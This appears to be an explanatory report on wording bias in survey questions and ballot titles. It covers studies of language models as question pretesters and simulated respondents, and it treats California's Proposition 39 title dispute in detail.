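In the checklist, "bias" has a narrower meaning than in a political argument. It covers difficult recall, difficult arithmetic, sensitive subjects, sensitive wording and answers that seem more socially acceptable than others. None of the checklist's specific decisions is about whether a word is associated with one side of a dispute, so a question that called the rent limit a "price control" could pass them all.

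*LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) tested whether models could find problems planted in 20 survey questions, which avoids relying on one expert's opinion. It added seven questions from the European Social Survey as a comparison. The best set-up, in which a model followed a guided script for a simulated cognitive interview, found 75% of the planted problems and raised few false alarms. Simulated interviews and simulated expert reviews found different kinds of problem, so running both makes sense. Checking a 20-question survey took less than an hour and cost a few dollars.

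At that price, a pollster might as well have a model check every draft, but she should ask about slant directly:

> Here are a survey question and its answer choices. Name the opposing sides on this issue. For each side, list any word it would object to and any missing fact it would consider essential. Then say whether the form of the question or the order of the answers favours one side. If you find no problem, say so. Do not rewrite the question.

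The model is allowed to find nothing because, in Metheney and Yehle's results, comments near the end of a model's list were more likely to be off-topic. Some, for example, explained why groups hold different opinions. The models were apparently adding comments to fill all five places.

### Questions that models write

Models can also write the questions. *AI for Survey Design* tested five models on four subjects, including national politics. A poster about the study, *LLMs generate survey questions with quality comparable to those used in practice*, reports that 612 of the 900 questions were valid and that their quality was similar to that of questions already in use. The prompt mattered more than the model or its size. The quality scores came from the Survey Quality Predictor, a program that uses features such as a question's length and number of answer choices to estimate how well it measures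 something, but doesn't assess whether people would find it fair.

In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) cite work in which paid participants compared questions adapted by a model with conventional ones. The participants found the model's questions clearer and slightly less biased. This is encouraging, but the result is an average over all participants, so it can't show whether people who disagree about the subject agree about the wording.

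Rothschild and colleagues consider writing questions one of the less risky uses of AI in surveys, because a researcher can read the draft before anyone answers it. They also warn that people without survey training may trust a model's advice too much. A human check works well for confusing questions but less well for slanted ones, so one reviewer from each party, or at least one colleague who disagrees with the researcher about the issue, should read the model's drafts.

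There appears to be no published study in which people on opposing sides of an issue rated survey questions written by a model. Existing research shows that models can find many of the flaws that specialists look for and can write questions that pollsters could use, but not that rival sides would accept those questions. PARETO's ratings come from people on opposing sides, but they are for answers of about 150 words. The same kind of study on single questions would probably be cheaper, since each participant could read many more of them.

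### Trying out a question on simulated respondents

A pollster might hope to learn from simulated respondents whether a question will divide conservatives from liberals. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested this on an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They gave GPT-4.1 demographic details and 258 answers from each of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey. For each person, the model then answered 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. The researchers registered its predictions before the 2026 survey began, so the results couldn't have been in its training data.

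A rank correlation of 1 means that the model put the questions in exactly the right order, and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the real one. The correlation was 0.71 for the average answer and 0.88 for the difference between city and county residents, but only 0.08 for the difference between conservatives and liberals. The model correctly predicted which of these last two groups would give the higher answer on 52% of the questions, about the same as chance.

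Part of the failure comes from the questions, which were mostly about topics such as local businesses, travel and opening windows. Conservatives and liberals differed so little on these that two random halves of the real sample had a correlation of only 0.35. The model might do better on abortion or taxes, where the differences are larger and better known. One version with extra training on the 2024 survey reached 0.54, but another trained on 2025 data reached only 0.11. Bafna and colleagues advise against using simulations to test questions related to ideology, especially in local surveys. They leave the effects of alternative wordings, which a drafter most needs to predict, for future research.

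The simulated responses also overstated how much residents knew. The model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood, but 56% of real residents said they knew nothing about it. This would be a serious problem in testing a question on tax policy, because the simulated responses might reflect knowledge of who pays a tax that many real respondents lack.

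### Three ways to ask about the estate tax

The federal estate tax shows how these choices work in a single question. The United States government taxes what people leave when they die, before their heirs receive it. For deaths in 2026, the first $15 million is exempt and the rate above that is 40%. Property left to a spouse or a charity is generally exempt, and a married couple can usually combine their exemptions to pass on $30 million untaxed. Well under 1% of deaths lead to any tax. People who want to abolish the tax often call it the "death tax".

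The versions below are untested illustrations. Each would have the same answer options: strongly favour, somewhat favour, somewhat oppose, strongly oppose and not sure.

| Version | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you favour or oppose the federal death tax?" | It is short, and it uses a name that many people know from campaigns. | It uses one side's name for the tax and may suggest that everyone's family pays. |
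| "Do you favour or oppose the federal estate tax?" | It is short, uses the standard legal name and allows comparison with other polls that use that name. | People who don't know what the tax is have to guess who pays. |
| "When someone dies, the federal government taxes what they leave above $15 million at a rate of 40%. Do you favour or oppose this tax?" | It tells everyone who pays and how much, without using either name. | It is longer, it teaches people something before they answer, and the figures may sway them. |

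"Death tax" is accurate in one sense, since a death triggers the tax, but supporters of the tax would still have good reason to object because the name leaves out the exemption. A pollster might use the term to test how well it works as a campaign slogan, but she shouldn't report the result as the public's view of the tax.

"Estate tax" sounds more neutral than "death tax", and a pollster can defend it as the term used in the law, but it may still mislead people in either direction. "Estate" makes some people think of mansions, while others may know that a modest house also counts as part of an estate and worry about their own. Opponents of the tax could object to the first effect and supporters to the second.

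The third version solves this by stating the threshold, but the choice of figures also matters. Opponents could say that giving only the $15 million exemption makes the tax sound like a painless charge on the very rich, while supporters could say that giving only the 40% rate makes people fear for the family home. Including both figures seems fairest.

Each side could still ask for more detail. Opponents might want the question to mention family farms and businesses, or that the owner may already have paid income tax on the money. Supporters might reply that much of the growth in the value of large fortunes has never been subject to income tax. Including all of this would turn the question into an issue description with answer choices at the end. Pollsters can use that format to learn what people think after hearing both cases, but few have room for it in an ordinary survey.

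The second version measures current opinion, including any mistaken beliefs about who pays, while the third is closer to what people would think if they knew the basic facts. A pollster who wants to measure both has to ask the second version first, because people can't forget the exemption once they have read about it. Some will stick to their first answer to seem consistent, so she should also give a random group only the third version.

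A language model can help by shortening the third version or listing the objections each side might raise, but the pollster should supply the legal figures. Until Congress changed the law in July 2025, the exemption was due to fall by about half in 2026, so a model working from older text could give the wrong number without warning. The exemption also rises with inflation from 2027, so a question that is correct now will need updating.

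The pollster can test the drafts by giving each version to a random third of a sample and comparing the answers. She can then ask new readers from both sides whether someone who shares their view could answer each question accurately. This suits a survey question better than asking whether it represents their view. She could sort those readers into sides using both the second and third versions, in case the wording affects which side a reader is placed on.

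If "death tax" and "estate tax" get the same answers, she should use "estate tax", since supporters of the tax can reasonably object to "death tax". If the third version gets very different answers, she shouldn't assume that the shorter question was slanted, because many respondents may not have known about the exemption. She can publish both results with the exact wording of each question.

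## Writing ballot titles and summaries

An election office has to print one ballot title for all voters, while a pollster who doubts a word can test two wordings and publish both results. The vote can also change the law. Campaigns fight hard over the wording, and states differ considerably in who writes the title.

### Who writes the official text

In California the attorney general, an elected politician, writes a title and summary of up to 100 words for the voter guide and a condensed ballot label of up to 75 words for the ballot itself. The 75 words include a cost estimate from the Legislative Analyst, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser. By law the text must be "true and impartial" and must "neither be an argument, nor be likely to create prejudice", as the California Court of Appeal noted in *Bonta v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024). Voters get at least 20 days to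 challenge it in court before printing starts.

The political scientist Thad Kousser told KPBS that California invites lawsuits by having a partisan write ballot titles and summaries (*Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition*, 2026). Republicans have tried and failed to move the job to the Legislative Analyst. Kousser doubts that a party with a majority in the legislature will give up an arrangement that may benefit it. *The Real Threat to California Election Integrity?*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, suggests giving the job to the analyst or a panel of retired judges.

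Oregon's attorney general also drafts ballot titles, but must take public comments on a draft before certifying it. The title consists of a caption of up to 15 words, two statements of up to 25 words each on the results of a yes vote and a no vote, and a summary of up to 125 words. Commenters who are still dissatisfied can go to the state supreme court. The attorney general therefore receives objections while still able to act on them voluntarily. In California, the formal period for objections opens after the attorney general has certified the text.

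In Oregon, a committee of two supporters and two opponents of a measure writes the longer explanatory statement, of up to 500 words, for the voters' pamphlet. The four choose a fifth member together, and if they can't agree, the secretary of state appoints one. The process aims for a text that both sides accept, as far as two committed advocates can speak for each. The fifth member has a lot of influence when the pairs disagree, so it helps that neither pair can choose that person alone.

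Oregon has also had ordinary voters describe measures, through its Citizens' Initiative Review. About two dozen randomly selected voters, balanced to resemble the electorate, spend several days questioning both campaigns and independent experts. They then write a page for the pamphlet with the facts they think voters most need and the best reasons to vote each way. The panelists aren't campaigning for either side, but after days of study they no longer read the measure as a first-time reader would. A panel for every measure would also be expensive, and the review doesn't change the title.

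### How Britain tests its questions

Britain's Electoral Commission, an independent body, tests proposed referendum questions on voters in interviews and small discussion groups. It also consults campaigners and plain-language specialists. It then advises the government or legislature, which makes the final decision.

For the 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission found that "Do you agree" could nudge people towards yes, as agree-or-disagree questions do in surveys. It recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and the Scottish Government accepted the change.

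The original question for the 2016 referendum on the European Union asked whether the United Kingdom should remain a member, with the answers yes and no. Some people told the Electoral Commission that this favoured staying, because the question named only that option. Parliament accepted the Commission's recommendation to add "or leave the European Union" to the question and to replace yes and no with answers that began "Remain" and "Leave".

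In both referendums, the side that the first draft seemed to help lost, though this doesn't show that the new wording decided either outcome. The 2016 margin of under four points was small enough for a wording effect to matter, but there was no vote with the old question to compare.

California already uses answers like the British ones for referendums, which ask voters to approve or reject an existing law. The choices are "Keep the law" and "Overturn the law". For initiatives, such as a new constitutional amendment, the choices are still "Yes" and "No", so voters have to learn what each answer means from the title alone.

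The Commission's method is the closest official equivalent to the tests described earlier, since the Commission asks the public and both campaigns about slant before the vote. However, the method is mostly qualitative. A few dozen conversations can reveal that "Do you agree" bothers people, but not whether both sides find the replacement equally acceptable.

### Two titles for Proposition 39

California's Proposition 39, on the ballot in November 2026, would have required people who vote in person to show government-issued identification. People who vote by mail would have written the last four digits of an ID number on the envelope, which had to match the number they had chosen for their registration. Officials would have had to make "best efforts" to verify the citizenship of registered voters and report each year what share they had verified. The state would also have offered a free voter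 ID card. Under existing law, voters sign a list at the polls or the envelope of their mail ballot. About 13 million of the 16 million Californians who voted in November 2024 used mail ballots, according to *Proposition 39*, the measure's entry in the California Secretary of State's voter guide.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, first titled the measure *Establishes Additional Voter Identification and Citizenship Verification Requirements* (2025), and supporters collected signatures on petitions with that title. On July 3, 2026, with the measure's text unchanged, he certified a new ballot title: "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification."

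Californians for Voter ID, the campaign for the measure, sued and set out its case in its *Verified Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026). Lawyers for California Attorney General Bonta replied in their *Answer to Verified Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026).

| Disputed point | Supporters of the measure | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| "Prohibits citizens from voting" | The measure controls which ballots officials count. Someone without ID could still cast a provisional ballot, which officials would count after verifying who cast it. | The measure requires identification both to cast a ballot and to have it counted, and a ballot that officials may not count is not a vote. |
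| Voting by mail | Most voters would write down four digits and present nothing to anyone. | Giving digits from an ID is one way of presenting identification, and the summary explains how it works. |
| Citizenship checks | The label leaves out one of the measure's two main purposes, although it uses only 61 of its 75 words. | Most of this part restates existing duties, and nobody has defined "best efforts". |
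| The earlier title | Bonta described the same text neutrally for ten months. | The law allows the two titles to differ, and he changed the titles of all nine voter-proposed initiatives on the ballot. |

Bonta's lawyers also counted words to show that he had not neglected the citizenship provisions. Those provisions take up 64 of the measure's 474 words, or 13.5%, and 17 of the 100 words in his title and summary. The comparison leaves out the label, which is the text printed on the ballot and does not mention the provisions.

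Bonta's stronger evidence is that attorneys general had used similar language for six of the eight other voter ID initiatives Californians had submitted in the previous 20 years. Jerry Brown's 2009 summary of one began "Prohibits citizens from voting at the polls unless they present" a photo ID. So Bonta did not invent a phrase to damage this campaign. But every attorney general in those years was a Democrat, and a party can describe a policy it dislikes in the same unflattering way for decades. The consistency is useful evidence about motive, but little evidence of whether supporters of voter ID would find the phrase fair.

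### The court's ruling

On August 6, 2026, the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled for Bonta in *Californians for Voter ID, Yes on 39, et al. vs Weber* (2026). Judge Jennifer Rockwell interpreted the measure as requiring identification when a person casts a ballot, so someone without it could not vote in person. She wrote that the title would still be accurate even if the measure only stopped officials from counting ballots cast without identification, because voting means taking part in a decision and an uncounted ballot has no effect on the decision.

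On the missing citizenship provisions, she accepted that maintaining the rolls and verifying citizenship reflected existing law. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because the passages she cited from the Legislative Analyst cover removing ineligible people from the rolls and how voters identify themselves, but don't mention checking citizenship against government data. The analyst begins the account of the proposal with that check and describes it as something the measure "requires". Bonta may still have been entitled to leave it out of a 75-word label, but a supporter could reasonably say that the official description omitted a real change.

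Rockwell also wrote that anyone who disliked the title's "prohibitive framing" was objecting to the measure itself. But a person can accept every legal effect of the measure and still object to the title's verb. The measure can also be described as a set of requirements, as Bonta had done for most of a year, and the research on "forbid" and "allow" gives supporters good reason to care which verb he uses.

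The campaign appealed, Lucas reports, but the voter guide went out with Bonta's title.

### How a lawful title can fail with one side

To win, the campaign needed clear and convincing proof that the title was false, misleading or otherwise in breach of the elections code. Courts presume that the attorney general's text is accurate, and they uphold a title "if reasonable minds may differ" about whether it is good enough, according to an earlier decision that Bonta's lawyers quoted. Under a test of acceptance, such disagreement is instead a reason to write a new title.

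The 2024 case about Proposition 5 shows how much this standard allows. The measure would have let voters approve certain local bonds with 55% of the vote instead of two-thirds. The ballot label mentioned the 55% but not the two-thirds, so a reader could miss that the measure made bonds easier to pass. A trial judge ordered the attorney general to add the current threshold, which would have fit within the word limit. The California Court of Appeal reversed the order, partly because the label was accurate and partly because the full summary included the two-thirds threshold. Pennsylvania's ballot question on judges' retirement age had a similar omission.

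The appeal judges added that the challengers had "presented no evidence establishing voters will be misled". A campaign could try to supply such evidence by showing the official label to one random group and a label with the extra fact to another, then asking both whether the measure makes bonds easier or harder to approve. It would have to move quickly, because it would have only 20 days to sue. An attorney general has more time. Proposition 39 became eligible for the ballot on April 24, ten weeks before Bonta certified the new title, which is long enough to test several versions.

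None of this shows how many ordinary supporters of Proposition 39 disliked the title. A campaign committee and one voter brought the case, and a campaign has tactical reasons to complain. No approval scores exist for either title.

Courts elsewhere have intervened when a text misstated or omitted a legal effect. Lucas describes two cases from 2026. In Missouri, a Republican secretary of state approved language for a measure on abortion and gender transition that omitted the measure's repeal of an amendment voters had passed in 2024. An appeals court rewrote the language. In Massachusetts, the attorney general wrote in the summary of an income tax cut that the rate on long-term capital gains would stay the same, when the measure would have lowered it. The state's highest court kept the measure off the ballot. A model can help catch such mistakes because a reviewer can check its answer against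 the legal text, but readers on each side have to judge whether "prohibits" is a fair verb.

### "Gerrymander" in Ohio and "fairness" in Virginia

Democrats have also lost this kind of dispute. A 2024 Ohio measure would have had a citizens' commission draw election districts instead of politicians. Its supporters, who included most of the state's leading Democrats, said it would ban gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour a party. The Republican-controlled Ballot Board wrote that the commission would be "required to gerrymander", because it would have to match each party's share of seats to its share of the statewide vote. The Ohio Supreme Court allowed the word, and voters rejected the measure.

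In Virginia in April 2026, Republicans were the ones who objected. The Democratic legislature asked voters to adopt new congressional districts temporarily "to restore fairness in the upcoming elections". According to Lucas, the new map would have increased the Democrats' advantage from 6–5 to 10–1. The measure passed with 51% of the vote, but the state's highest court later threw it out because the legislature had not followed the procedure for amending the constitution.

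"Restore fairness", like the clerk's "to encourage new housing", states the sponsors' argument as fact. The earlier instruction to avoid terms that only one side uses would probably have removed it. That instruction would not have removed "gerrymander", because both sides in Ohio used the word to accuse each other. A drafter should therefore also tell the model to avoid words of praise or blame when the sides dispute whether they apply, and to describe the rule instead. For Ohio, that might mean saying who would draw the districts and what formula they would follow.

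### Polls before the vote

Voters rejected Proposition 39, as LAist reported in *Prop 39* (2026). There isn't enough evidence to attribute the result to its ballot title.

No published poll appears to have given the two titles to random halves of a sample. The Institute of Governmental Studies at Berkeley did poll voters before and after the title changed. In March 2026, 44% of voters supported the measure and 45% opposed it, according to KQED's *California Voters Appear to Support a Billionaire Tax*. By August the figures were 42% and 51%, as NBC Palm Springs reported in *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds* (2026). Opposition grew after the new title appeared, but there were also five months of campaigning between the polls. The measure already lacked majority support in March, under Bonta's first title.

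Party loyalty may have reduced the effect of the wording. In the August poll, 93% of Republicans supported the measure and 80% of Democrats opposed it (Lucas, 2026, *California Bucks National Trend as Voter ID Initiative Faces Uphill Fight*). Endorsements may also have reduced it, since Burnett and Kogan found that they weaken the effect of wording, and California's label lists supporters and opponents after the cost estimate.

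A split-ballot experiment on the two titles would need about 1,570 people per title to detect a five-point difference in support. It wouldn't show which words caused the difference, because the titles differ in several ways. One uses "establishes" and the other "prohibits". Only the second refers to "citizens" as the people affected, and only the first mentions citizenship checks. A more useful experiment would include versions that each change just one of these features.

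### A third title

The two sides' legal arguments overlap more than their preferred titles do. Supporters said that the measure decides which ballots officials count. Bonta's lawyers complained that supporters wanted a title with the rule but without its consequence, that a vote without identification "will not count". A title could state both:

> Requires voters to provide government-issued identification for their ballots to count.

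The rest of the label might read:

> This initiative constitutional amendment would require voters to show government-issued ID when voting in person or, when voting by mail, to write the last four digits of the ID number in their registration on the ballot envelope. Officials would have to try to verify voters' citizenship and report the results every year.

Nobody has tested this illustration on voters. With the Legislative Analyst's 24-word cost estimate, it comes to 75 words if "government-issued" counts as two.

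Supporters would probably object that:

- "For their ballots to count" still sounds like a threat. They might prefer "to verify voters' identity", which gives the purpose they have in mind.
- Mail voters would provide four digits, and "provide government-issued identification" could make them think they need to send a copy of a card.
- The label omits the free ID card. The California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 39*, which the campaign wrote, puts the free card in a heading.

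Opponents would probably object that:

- "Requires" makes a barrier sound like paperwork. The head of a voting rights project at UCLA estimated that at least a million registered Californians lacked the necessary credentials, ArcaMax reported.
- The label doesn't warn that an honest mistake could cost someone a vote. The League of Women Voters of California's *No on Prop 39 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists blank fields, wrong digits and confusion about which ID to use.
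- "Verify voters' citizenship" suggests that noncitizens are voting in significant numbers.

Some of these complaints justify a change. The one about mail voters raises a question of fact, which a drafter can settle by asking readers whether someone voting by mail would have to show an ID card. If many say yes, the title should use "identification or ID digits", which would require cutting three words elsewhere.

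The complaint about honest mistakes is harder to assess. The Hoover Institution's *Proposition Lab* points out that California officials already contact voters about defective mail ballots and that voters have 22 days after the election to fix the problem, so it predicts that few valid votes would be lost. But the legislature would have had to pass further laws to put the measure into effect, and a label's drafter can't promise how those laws would treat a wrong digit.

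Mentioning the free card would leave no room for most of the sentence on citizenship, which supporters also want. They could decide which matters more to them. Opponents should then have a chance to say whether the result reads like an advertisement.

A nonpartisan author would not have avoided all this. Supporters cited the Legislative Analyst's one-sentence account of a yes vote as neutral. It states that voters would have to present "additional identifying information", but leaves out that the information must come from a government ID and what happens to a ballot without it. Opponents would have had good grounds to complain if that had been the title.

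### Reading level

A title can be fair and still be too difficult for many of the people who have to vote on it. A common measure is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, developed for the US Navy, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

| Title for Proposition 39 | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
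| Establishes additional voter identification… | 8 | 29 | 30 |
| Prohibits citizens from voting unless… | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Requires voters to provide… (illustrative) | 12 | 24 | 13 |

By this formula, the title that supporters preferred is by far the hardest to read, and the one they challenged in court is easier. Bonta could fairly say that his version tells an ordinary reader more plainly what would happen at the polls. Long abstract phrases like "verification requirements" may seem neutral partly because they are dull, and a voter who doesn't understand them learns little about the measure.

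The formula was made for longer passages and gives odd results on a single sentence, such as a grade level of 30, which doesn't exist in any school. In the illustrative title, replacing "identification" with "ID" would lower the grade from 13 to 9, although both words mean the same to almost everyone. The formula also can't detect ambiguity. A drafter can use it to spot a title with too many long words, then ask real readers what they think the ballot measure does.

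Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, scores ballot measures for readability but not for bias. Its managing editor for ballot measures told Lucas that, among 800 measures, the ones with more complex language were somewhat more likely to pass. This doesn't show that complex language helps a measure pass, because complicated measures may differ in other ways. For example, more of them may be bond issues or technical amendments with no organised opposition.

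Language models are well suited to simplifying ballot titles. A model can produce 20 plainer versions of a title in a minute, and a program can score them. But plainer words are often blunter, as "prohibits" is compared with "establishes requirements", so a request for simple language could unintentionally push a draft towards one side. Each simplified version therefore needs the same check with both sides as the original.

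### What AI has done with ballot measures so far

AI has mostly been used after officials have written the title. Before the November 2024 election, the BallotBot experiment gave Californians a chatbot that used the official voter guide to answer questions about the state's ballot measures. Another experiment tested an AI voter guide on 2,474 voters. In 2026 the voters' pamphlet in Lane County, Oregon, included material from simulated citizen juries, an AI counterpart to the panels of the Citizens' Initiative Review.

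None of these had people on opposing sides rate an official ballot title, and no published study appears to have done so. The chatbot and the voter guide instead help people who want to know more. A voter who misreads a title can ask a chatbot what the measure does, but most people who misread one don't realize they need to.

A chatbot that relies on official material can also reproduce its slant. California's voter guide prints Bonta's title at the top of every page of its Proposition 39 analysis, and even above the supporters' argument. A model given those pages will process "prohibits citizens from voting" repeatedly, and may use it as the ordinary description of the measure. Developers should give the chatbot the legal text and the analyst's report with the title removed, then check whether its answers change.

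The simulated juries need more caution. A panel of real voters has some authority because its members are residents who had to listen to each other. Simulated respondents predicted partisan reactions badly in the headline and Baltimore studies, and those results give no reason to expect a simulated jury to do better on a county measure. It might produce a good list of arguments, which the campaigns could correct, but readers could easily mistake the list for a finding about what their neighbours would conclude.

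The missing study would not be difficult to run. Researchers could collect official titles written by Republicans and Democrats for measures in several states, have a model draft alternatives from the legal text alone, and show both sets to people in other states who had not seen the originals. Because titles are short, each participant could rate many of them. The ratings would show how people on each side judge the official titles and the AI drafts, and whether partisan officials write titles that mainly their own side accepts.

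### Who would answer for an AI draft

In California, only the attorney general has the duty to issue a ballot title, and a court held in 2011 that no other office could take over the job unless the state first amended its Political Reform Act. If his staff used a language model to draft the title, he would still certify the text, and anyone who sued over it would have to name him as its author.

It's less clear how much deference an AI draft would deserve. Courts defer to the attorney general because they expect him to exercise "judgment and discretion" in choosing a measure's main points. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 ruling addressed an official who copied a model's answer without thinking about it. A challenger might argue that such an official had exercised no judgment. The official could respond with a record of the request, the model and version, the drafts he rejected and the reasons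 for his choice.

Such a record would also guard against a subtler abuse, in which an official who opposes a measure asks a model for 50 titles, keeps the accurate ones, and picks the one that lowers support most in a private poll. Each of the 50 might survive in court, and the official could say that an impartial machine wrote the chosen title. Models make this search easy, so an office should publish its rule for choosing among drafts before anyone sees them. For example, it could promise to discard inaccurate titles, score each remaining title by its approval among whichever side likes it less, and use the title with the highest score.

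The company behind the model may also have a stake in the measure. A measure to tax data centres or regulate chatbots would affect the firms whose models the state might use. Where one exists, a model from a company with no interest in the measure would be a better choice, and officials should disclose which model they used.

Mistakes can hurt people who didn't make them. In Massachusetts the attorney general's office wrote the false sentence about capital gains, but the supporters of the tax cut, which two-thirds of voters had backed in a poll, lost their place on the ballot. The harm to them would have been the same if a model had invented the sentence and a busy lawyer had let it through. A named official should therefore check every legal claim in an AI draft against the measure and sign the result, early enough that any errors the two campaigns find can still be corrected.
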